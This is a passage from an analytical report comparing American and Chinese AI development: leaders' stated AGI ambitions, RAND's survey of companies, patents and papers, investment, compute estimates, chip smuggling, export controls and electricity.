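These men have reasons to sound ambitious. Qian notes that Zhang gave an interview about self-improving AI just before Z.ai sold shares to the public. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it benefits if customers expect to need a lot more of it. Liang's statement is perhaps the most believable, because DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, paid for all its work and it had no outside investors to impress. Other Chinese executives are openly doubtful. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, thinks even the best current systems fall well short of AGI,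 and his answer on how to reach it is "we don't know".

A developer can also want AGI but see no need to race for it, if it believes it can quickly copy whoever gets there first. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had recently hired from OpenAI, argued there that once somebody has shown a technical path to work, Chinese teams can copy it fast and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. In the fuller translation, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he also says China may lack enough people who will take very risky bets on new methods, so he wasn't presenting following as an ideal.

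Tang Jie was gloomier. He told the summit that some people thought Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but that the gap "might still be widening" because the Americans keep most of their large models closed. He said Zhipu would keep scaling up its models while it looked for new architectures and ways for a model to go on learning, which suggests that he isn't content to follow.

### American companies and their government

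Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that allied countries build up AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips, but by September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace.

The U.S. government's own aim is less clear. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose advice to Congress is not binding, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum does not set developers that goal. Under President Biden, according to Transformer, the view became popular in Washington that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Officials responded mainly by restricting China's supply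 of chips. To the extent that the American government has had an AGI policy, it has been to keep China from acquiring AGI first and to leave development to companies.

The companies compete mainly with each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies, and that the race between the United States and China began as "a fiction". The first claim fits what the companies do, but Chinese developers also compete with each other. Tang Jie described the makers of China's leading models as repeatedly overtaking one another.

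### The race as a lobbying argument

American companies have been telling Washington for most of a decade that the United States is in an AI race with China. Transformer's history of these claims, which draws on a forthcoming paper, begins in 2017, when China published its first national AI plan. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in testimony after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

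Studies of the written record have found the same pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed AI oversight hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses connected light regulation with American values, and some senators then did the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examined companies' responses to the White House's request for advice on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global competition. OpenAI has also cited the race to argue against copyright rules.

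All this is good evidence that companies made the argument where they stood to gain from it. It is weaker evidence that the argument changed anyone's mind, because a senator who repeats a witness's point may have already believed it. It also does not show that the companies were insincere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that some people probably believe their own story and that others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

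The two sides have also shared a funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The publication Transformer, which questions the race, discloses that the foundation is its main funder and also funded the think tank CSET, which argues that China is pursuing AGI.

The idea of a race to general intelligence could also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

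### One dialogue, two names

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

The American name may mean no more than the Chinese one, because the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Munga noted. The names therefore don't establish that the Americans are thinking about superintelligence and the Chinese about ordinary software. According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. Chinese officials kept the word out of their own title but were otherwise polite about it. Diplomats would do roughly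 the same whatever their leaders thought of AGI, so the episode favours Chan's reading slightly, if at all.

### Words and actions

Chan suggests judging Beijing by what it does. He argues that a government racing towards AGI would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, bring the country's computing power under central control and stop companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he saw Beijing doing none of these things.

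The chip test does not settle whether China is aiming at AGI, because a government that wanted AGI but refused to depend on American suppliers would also limit imports to protect its own chipmakers. Johnson describes a similar aim. Schneider suggests instead that a government with longer timelines can wait for domestic chips. The import limits are therefore better evidence that China is not rushing to reach AGI than that it does not want AGI. The scattered computing power is stronger evidence for Chan's view. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small clusters, and a government in a hurry could have pooled them regardless of where they were made.

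Companies have to be judged separately. In early 2025, Wu called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal, and the company committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its capital spending in the previous decade. That commitment makes his statement more credible, although it is smaller than the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

Chan's test of open models may soon give a different result. At the July 2026 conference, leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But there were also public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. By Chan's reasoning, such restrictions would be a sign that Beijing had begun to race. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the discussion of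 restrictions comes from real concern that the models might not behave as intended or from worry about technology and know-how leaking out.

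## What companies in each country build

American and Chinese AI companies differ much more in what they sell than in the kinds of model they train. About a fifth of the companies in each country build foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. But a Chinese AI company is twice as likely as an American one to work on manufacturing, and about six times as likely to make humanoid robots.

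These numbers come from *AI Development in the United States and China*, which RAND published on 17 August 2026. RAND examined companies individually, whereas most commentators rely on government plans or a few famous laboratories. 刘 (2026), in *美智库*, adapted the study for Chinese readers. A Hong Kong commentary, HK01's *美國蘭德智庫細查逾1000家中美AI公司 發現中美AI的「真正差異」*, is more critical of the study's method. The two accounts agree on the main figures.

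### How RAND found the companies

RAND sought for-profit companies that are headquartered in China or the United States and develop AI themselves. This excluded firms that pass their customers' questions on to ChatGPT and firms that only rent out data centres. It collected 26,629 candidates from a database of people's careers, records of papers and patents, and lists of AI companies. A language model then screened them. HK01 reports that a company was rejected if the model's reason for including it contained a word like "possibly" or "seems". The screening left 1,181 companies, 743 American and 438 Chinese.

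Search agents running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then classified each company by characteristics such as field, product and type of model, making about thirty searches per company. To check the results, people classified 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing the agents' answers. RAND kept only the variables on which people and agents agreed more than 90 percent of the time. But the sample was small. Agreement on 23 of 25 companies is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 74 percent, and a random sample of that size would include only about nine Chinese companies.

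The Chinese companies were also harder to research. HK01 points out that the evidence came mainly from English sources, that fewer Chinese engineers have online professional profiles, and that much Chinese AI work happens inside state-owned companies, banks and power grids that don't publicise it. 刘 says readers should treat the Chinese counts as minimums. CSET met a similar problem in 2021, when it used Chinese-language web data to find companies active in AI and found that two leading commercial databases didn't label most of them as AI companies.

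A looser definition gives very different totals. A Chinese government institute counted 13,725 American and 6,003 Chinese AI companies as of September 2025, according to *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements counted only 1,246 in 32 economies in *The geography of AI firms* (2026), even though it included suppliers of computing power and cloud services, which RAND left out. America has the most companies in both RAND's count and the Chinese institute's, but its lead over China is 1.7 to 1 in RAND's and 2.3 to 1 in the institute's.

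### Similar models, different products

The shares below are RAND's. The approximate numbers of companies are each share multiplied by the country's total, rounded to the nearest five. A company can appear in several rows.

| What the company works on | US share | China share | US companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | 19% | 19% | 140 | 85 |
| Health and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 210 | 75 |
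| Scientific research | 10% | 5% | 75 | 20 |
| Cybersecurity | 7% | 3% | 50 | 15 |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 110 | 130 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 110 | 115 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 55 |
| Software only, no hardware | 61% | 26% | 455 | 115 |
| Self-driving | 7% | 14% | 50 | 60 |
| Ground robots, including four-legged ones | 16% | 24% | 120 | 105 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 55 |

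The differences between fields are too big to be chance. If the companies were random samples, chance could explain a gap of about 5 percentage points in manufacturing, but the actual gap is 15. Classification errors and missing Chinese data are a more serious worry, but they would have to be large and skewed in one direction to reverse the pattern.

The two countries differ less in the number of companies, shown in the last two columns, than in the shares. America has roughly as many companies working on transport as China does, and slightly more making ground robots, because it has so many more AI companies in total. Humanoid robots are the only physical product in the table where China is far ahead in both share and number. A Chinese AI company is more likely than an American one to work on machines, but that doesn't mean few American companies do.

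Defence has one of the most uneven ratios, with 13 percent of American companies working in it against 4 percent of Chinese ones. RAND also found public evidence of military links for 30 percent of the American companies and 16 percent of the Chinese. RAND warns that the Chinese figures are probably too low, since state-owned institutions do much of the defence work and disclose little. HK01 thinks the whole study measures willingness to disclose as much as it measures ability, which seems fair for the defence figures.

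HK01 also attributes the different products to company structure. About 57 percent of the Chinese companies belong to diversified business groups, compared with 29 percent of the American ones, and a carmaker or an appliance group will naturally put AI into cars or appliances. RAND's data includes the carmaker BYD, which trains its own driving models, as an AI developer. HK01's further claim that American AI grows next to universities and Chinese AI next to factories is too simple. Beijing, which HK01 calls the centre for research and models, has 159 of the Chinese companies, more than the manufacturing provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu combined (145).

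### How much is unknown about the models

RAND reports that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, is the most common architecture in both countries. It found transformers at 28 percent of American companies and 27 percent of Chinese ones, and convolutional networks, an older design often used for images, at 13 and 11 percent.

But RAND couldn't determine the architecture at 56 percent of the American companies and 68 percent of the Chinese ones. If the transformer figures are shares of all companies, which fits the other numbers, the true share could be anywhere from 28 to 84 percent in America and from 27 to 95 percent in China. Among the companies whose architecture is known, transformers account for nearly two-thirds in America and about five-sixths in China.

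HK01 argues from the same figures that a government can provide money and customers but can't easily tell a company which architecture to use. Chinese plans promote both robots and alternatives to the transformer, such as brain-inspired computing, but only the robots appear in RAND's data. HK01's conclusion is plausible, but the data can't establish it, because two-thirds of the Chinese entries are missing and RAND excluded universities and state laboratories, where much brain-inspired research probably takes place.

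The identical 19 percent for foundation models is also less certain than it looks, because RAND had no information on where 28 percent of the Chinese companies got their models. If those companies had trained their own foundation models at the same rate as the rest, China's share would be about 26 percent. The true share is probably lower, because a company that has trained its own foundation model usually wants people to know.

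In both countries, 19 percent of companies use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. HK01 reports that the American companies mostly use it to make language models give answers people prefer, while the Chinese companies mostly use it to teach robots to walk, cars to steer and production lines to adjust themselves.

### Counting companies and weighing them

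RAND gives every company the same weight, so OpenAI counts as much as a start-up with a dozen engineers. This can seriously distort conclusions about where a country's main effort goes.

A hypothetical country has one laboratory that owns 900,000 AI chips and 200 small companies that own 500 chips each. The laboratory is building a general-purpose model, and half of the small companies make robots.

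| Type of company | Share of companies | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|
| The giant laboratory | 0.5% | 90% |
| Robot makers | 50% | 5% |
| Other small companies | 50% | 5% |

Most of this country's companies make robots, but one laboratory building a general model has 90 percent of the country's computing power. If that laboratory closed, RAND's percentages would barely change, because they count companies rather than computing power.

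The standard way for economists to measure such lopsidedness is to square each company's market share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. In the invented country, the laboratory's share squared is 0.81 and the small companies add almost nothing, so the 201 companies are equivalent to about 1.2. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same index to the real industry. His figure for the use of frontier models works out to about nine equal-sized providers, whereas RAND's shares imply some 225 companies building foundation models in the two countries.

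In RAND's study, similar shares of American and Chinese companies have released an open-weight model, about 15 and 17 percent respectively. But when weighted by use, open models matter much more in Chinese AI than in American AI. RAND looked at OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can use around 300 models from different developers. On 30 April 2026, six of its nine busiest suppliers were Chinese, and all six had made their flagship models open-weight. Of the three American suppliers, only Google offered open weights, and only for its small Gemma models.

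Among the leading models on OpenRouter, Chinese ones went from almost no use in late 2024 to rough parity with American ones by April 2026. OpenRouter's data has its own bias, since the platform attracts programmers who watch their costs. Another RAND analysis, based on web traffic, put the Chinese share of worldwide use at only about 13 percent, up from 3 percent.

RAND's company count shows that Chinese developers lean towards physical industries. The data can't establish whether American developers put most of their resources into frontier models, because that would require figures on spending and chips.

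### Models, patents and papers

Stanford University's annual AI Index counts "notable" models, a category that depends on judgement. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) reports that the index listed 40 from American institutions and 15 from Chinese ones for 2024. In the 2026 edition, the United States was still producing more top-tier models, according to the news site MeriTalk. Companies made over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

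China's own registry gives a far larger number. Since 2023, developers have had to register public-facing generative AI with the authorities before launch. Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records in *China's AI Landscape* and found that private companies were driving development and that even frontier developers were pursuing specialised models, which is consistent with RAND's account. The filings do not correspond one-to-one with new models, because some are for services that use another company's model unchanged, while DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. The registry also leaves out systems that companies use only internally, so it would probably not include a model that inspects castings in a valve factory.

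Patent counts depend even more on the method of counting. According to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford research brief, an official American dataset identifies fewer than 40 percent of AI patents, and nearly 60 percent of the patents it flags aren't about AI. Zhu (2026) and three co-authors trained a language model on hand-labelled patents to classify them more accurately. Their model finds 91 percent of AI patents, and 97 percent of the patents it flags are about AI. Using it on data through 2023, they found that China had passed the United States in AI patents granted per year.

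They also found that the two countries' patents had become broadly similar in their mix of subfields. This counts against the view that the countries are working on different technologies, but it can be reconciled with RAND's results. A patent classifier might put a method for recognising objects in images in the same subfield whether it is used in an American program for reading X-rays or a Chinese robot.

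The number of patents is also a poor measure of their value. American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents, according to *China closes the AI model gap*, CIW's newsletter summary of the 2026 AI Index. Chinese inventors cite American frontier research far more than Americans cite Chinese research. A citation can mean that an inventor depends on the earlier work or just keeps up with the field.

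China leads in scientific papers too, and by 2026 it also led in total citations, MeriTalk reports. A year earlier, Li and Yin still ranked the United States first in highly cited papers. A country can lead in total citations without leading in highly cited papers if it publishes many moderately useful ones. Publication counts are also becoming a worse guide to frontier work, because they exclude breakthroughs that companies keep secret. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of the training data for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

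### How an index picks a winner

China leads on some measures and the United States on others. Li and Yin combined scores in seven areas into one total, which was 68.1 for the United States and 59.4 for China. The weight of each area is the most points a country can earn in it.

| Area | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
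| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 9.98 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.03 | 8.72 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.15 | 6.91 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

China outscores the United States only on social impact, which covers how far AI has spread through daily life and is the index's closest measure of diffusion. Li and Yin gave it 10 percent of the total weight. If that rose to 35 percent and the other weights shrank in proportion, China would lead overall by 62.4 to 60.6. It would overtake the United States at about 31 percent. If technical performance got 50 percent instead, as someone who prioritizes frontier models might prefer, the United States would lead by 75.5 to 62.3.

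These weights reflect different opinions about what AI is for, and none of them is wrong. Advocates of the two strategies disagree about that same question, so the total can't settle their argument. Li and Yin say they chose their weights by combining expert judgement with data, but no data can show that research is worth twice as much as adoption.

The scores also depend on what each area includes. Li and Yin cite China's industrial robots as evidence of social impact, but the robots could just as easily count toward industry, where America leads. Policy and governance contributes 3.6 points to America's 8.7-point lead, more than technical performance does, partly because American governments have passed many AI laws. A company that thinks regulation slows it down might not count those laws in America's favor.

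The index probably favours large countries too. Li and Yin also scored seven regions of China, and the highest score was 40.0, for the area around Shanghai. China as a whole scored 59.4. An average of the regions couldn't be higher than the best region's score, so the national score presumably depends heavily on totals, such as the number of papers or robots, which grow with the size of the country.

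## Spending and computing power

Money and chips measure effort better than RAND's count of companies, which couldn't show whether American developers put most of their resources into frontier models. On these measures, the United States leads China by between about 5 to 1 and 23 to 1, depending on what one counts. The range is wide largely because it is hard to tell what China has.

### What the money totals leave out

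Investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into those in China, according to the Stanford figures in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). California accounted for $218 billion of the American total.

The ratio of 23 to 1 makes Chinese spending look smaller than it is. Stanford warns that the Chinese figure "likely understates" the total, because databases of private deals leave out guidance funds, the state investment funds that steer money towards favoured industries. The databases also leave out what established companies spend from their own profits, which may be the bigger omission. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, reports that three Chinese firms had ordered more than $16 billion of Nvidia's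 H20 chips. Those orders were worth more than all the private AI investment Stanford recorded in China for 2025.

Capital expenditure covers this kind of spending, and there the gap looks smaller. Alibaba's three-year commitment comes to about $17 billion a year if the company spreads it evenly from 2025 through 2027. Microsoft spent nearly five times as much in 2025. This compares only two companies, and it compares planned spending with actual spending. A commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives a similar ratio of four or five to one for American companies against their Chinese counterparts, but a forum comment is weak evidence. The gap looks smaller by this measure partly because OpenAI and Anthropic raise their money from investors, while much of China's model development takes place inside companies like Alibaba and Tencent that can pay for it themselves.

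Announced state funds overstate Chinese spending. In an invented example, a Chinese city announces a 10 billion yuan AI fund, putting in 2 billion itself and expecting 3 billion from a provincial fund and 5 billion from private investors. If the private investors supply only 1 billion, the fund has 6 billion, or 600 million a year over ten years. An analyst who adds the city's announcement to the province's will also count 3 billion yuan twice. The $8.2 billion national fund for AI start-ups that RAND described is large next to Stanford's total for China. But even if the fund spent everything in one year and none of that money were already in the total, the American lead would shrink only from 23 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

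Low revenue also limits how much Chinese companies can keep spending. China's six leading AI firms have about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, produces most of the public estimates of computing power.

Data centres are used both to develop models and to answer customers' questions, so heavy spending on them doesn't by itself show an emphasis on frontier models. Qian cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which projects that by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will use 7 percent of their combined compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and 55 percent for post-training, which then teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. If that is right, the two companies will use about three-fifths of their compute to make better models. The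 estimate doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft, which rent much of their capacity to other businesses.

### How Epoch AI counts a country's chips

Neither government publishes an inventory of its country's AI chips, so Epoch AI infers national totals, partly from customs records of chips and servers that cross a border. It combines these records with estimates of domestic production, because a chip that Huawei makes and installs in China never passes through customs.

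To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as many operations per second as an H100, so 1,000 of them count as about 500 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, and it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

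Customs data also have problems. Most countries publish trade figures under six-digit product codes, and the Federal Reserve (2026) points out that these codes mix AI equipment with other goods, including personal laptops in one case. Two countries can also record the same trade differently. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

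Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's worldwide chip sales by dividing the company's quarterly revenue from AI chips by their estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's own statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. This gives a reasonably firm world total for the largest supplier, but it doesn't show where the chips ended up.

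### Seven to one

Epoch estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which gives the United States a roughly sevenfold lead. IFP puts the American share at about 75 percent, and Foreign Affairs gave figures of 70 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China. These estimates may be similar only because they all use Epoch's data.

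These shares are by location, which can differ from who owns or uses the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, including their data centres abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit particularly concerned about AI risk. An estimate by location counts those chips as Norway's. 80,000 Hours also says that renting abroad is China's biggest channel for American chips, mostly through Malaysia and Singapore. The 10 percent figure therefore understates what Chinese companies can use, though it isn't clear by how much.

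National shares can also change quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continued, about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold would have been sold within the past year. A country that went a year without new chips would therefore lose much of its share, but it could recover almost as fast once it gained access.

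### Huawei's output

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the processing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's share would reach only 6 percent. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Chinese chipmakers together delivered 1.65 million, according to Morales in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, and Epoch attributes 800,000 to Huawei in 2025. The United States also has suppliers besides Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped chips for Google equivalent to 2 million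 H100s, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

Huawei's immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and keep it supplied with data. China is only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch expects about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest use slower memory or foreign high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

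Some American accounts are more pessimistic about Huawei than these numbers warrant. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output, and a hundredfold increase would bring it close to Nvidia's expected 2028 output.

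Huawei does better on other measures. Its newest chip may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, and bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed for some parts of answering users. Huawei also links far more chips into one system, with 8,192 planned for late 2026 compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But it hasn't published measurements showing how well such a large system works.

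Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch based this partly on satellite images, in which spinning cooling-tower fans and parked cars suggested that a building was in use. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

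### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch blended two estimates, one based on court cases and news reports about chips that had left legitimate supply chains (a median of 530,000) and the other on reports about the market for banned chips inside China (700,000).

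The documented smuggling cases come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch says is about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million from those two sources. Adding each estimate of smuggling to this figure gives a rough total.

| Estimate | Smuggled | China's total stock | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
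| Median | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

Between a fifth and more than half of China's AI compute may have been smuggled, and the commonly cited figure of "about a third" is the middle of that range. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that authorities and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling.

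The median fits the customs-based estimate fairly well. Epoch says 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's stock, so the world had around 22 million H100-equivalents and China had 8 or 9 percent of them. Earlier estimates of smuggling by the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk also overlap with Epoch's, but this is weaker support because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch used part of the Center's model.

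### From seven to sixteen

80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, more than double the gap between the countries' shares in Epoch's data. Both figures could be right if the 16-fold gap is between the countries' leading laboratories, because a laboratory can use only part of its country's chips.

In the example below, the national figures are Epoch's, as percentages of world compute, and the shares that go to leading laboratories are invented.

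| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National compute | 72 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Share used by leading laboratories | 45% | 20% | 2.25 |
| Compute of leading laboratories | 32.4 | 2.0 | 16.2 |

The two figures agree only if American laboratories use a little over twice as large a share of their country's compute as Chinese laboratories do. That seems plausible, since China has spread its chips over many small clusters, and Colossus 2 is about 14 times the size of Horinger. If the Chinese laboratories in the example rented another 1 percent of the world's compute abroad, the ratio would fall from 16 to about 11.

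The laboratories' ratio is more useful for estimating how fast each country could build a better model, and the national ratio for estimating how much AI a whole economy could run.

### Export controls, from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain technical limits, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia responded by making weaker chips for China that complied with the rules, including the H20. In December 2024 the US also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, so Huawei has been relying on stockpiled memory.

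US chip export policy then changed repeatedly. The Biden administration's last major rule set up a worldwide licensing system. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes it as dictating who could import advanced chips, how many, and where they could install them. The Trump administration said in early 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, but by then China had bought almost $18 billion worth. It lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then imposed its own limits on imports of the chip.

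On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department eased licensing for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce the supply available to American customers. President Trump also put a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. The administration approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May Nvidia hadn't sold them any H200s because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Nvidia had made about 250,000 of the chips for China. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so those 250,000 chips would have added about 13 percent to China's stock of computing power at the end of 2025.

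None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting the best chips in a foreign data centre. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to prevent this. Chip suppliers will need permission to sell to data centres that let Chinese companies use more than the computing power of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It formally repeals the Biden system and exempts the systems of online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

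Reports disagree about when the rule starts. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says the requirements take effect in 90 days, while HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the rule took effect on 19 November. Different provisions may take effect on different dates. It is too early to know how much compute Chinese developers will lose, but enforcement can have a large effect. After Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours.

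### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Its reserve margin, the generating capacity beyond what it needs at peak demand, has never dropped below 80 percent, according to The Next Web's account of the AI Index. Decades of underinvestment in the American grid could delay new data centres.

Qian thinks people overstate China's advantage in electricity, because industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's supply and China generates less per person than America does. Her better argument is that electricity is useless for AI without chips. Horinger uses a figure of about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would together need about 1.8 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of two large power stations. China could supply several times that much power, but doing so would not give it more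 chips.

Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, which slightly eases China's chip shortage. It could matter much more if the United States ran short of power while China's chip supply grew. The commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking America in compute after 2030 for that reason, provided it learns to build the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch's forecast is compatible with this, since it doesn't expect China to have those machines before the end of the decade. Until then, the chip shortage probably outweighs the benefit of cheap electricity.

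### Chosen or forced

If the chip shortage pushed China towards applications, the emphasis should have appeared after the American export controls of October 2022, grown as the controls tightened and faded when Washington relaxed them. If China chose to emphasize applications freely, that emphasis should be visible before the controls began and continue even if they are relaxed.

| Date | Chinese plans and statements | American controls |
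|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Internet Plus" initiative | |
| July 2017 | First national AI plan | |
| October 2022 | | First broad limits on AI chips |
| Spring 2023 | Politburo stresses general AI | |
| October 2023 | | Tighter limits |
| December 2024 | | Ban on high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Xi asks for AI "strongly oriented toward applications" | Licences required for the H20 |
| July 2025 | | H20 restriction lifted |
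| August 2025 | AI Plus, with its 70 percent target | |
| January 2026 | Plan for AI in manufacturing | H200 licensing eased |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan, with a chapter on AI Plus | |
| November 2026 | | Limits on renting abroad |

China's interest in applications is older than the export controls. Internet Plus came seven years before them, and the 2017 plan already projected that related industries would grow to ten times the size of the AI industry. The timing of the Politburo's remark about general AI also doesn't fit the view that the controls forced China to focus on applications, since the remark came about half a year after the first controls.

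China set targets for how widely people use AI only in 2025, which better fits the view that US export controls on chips forced it to focus on applications. But ChatGPT came out the month after the first controls and gave every government a new reason to think about applications, so the dates alone aren't enough to separate the effects of the two.

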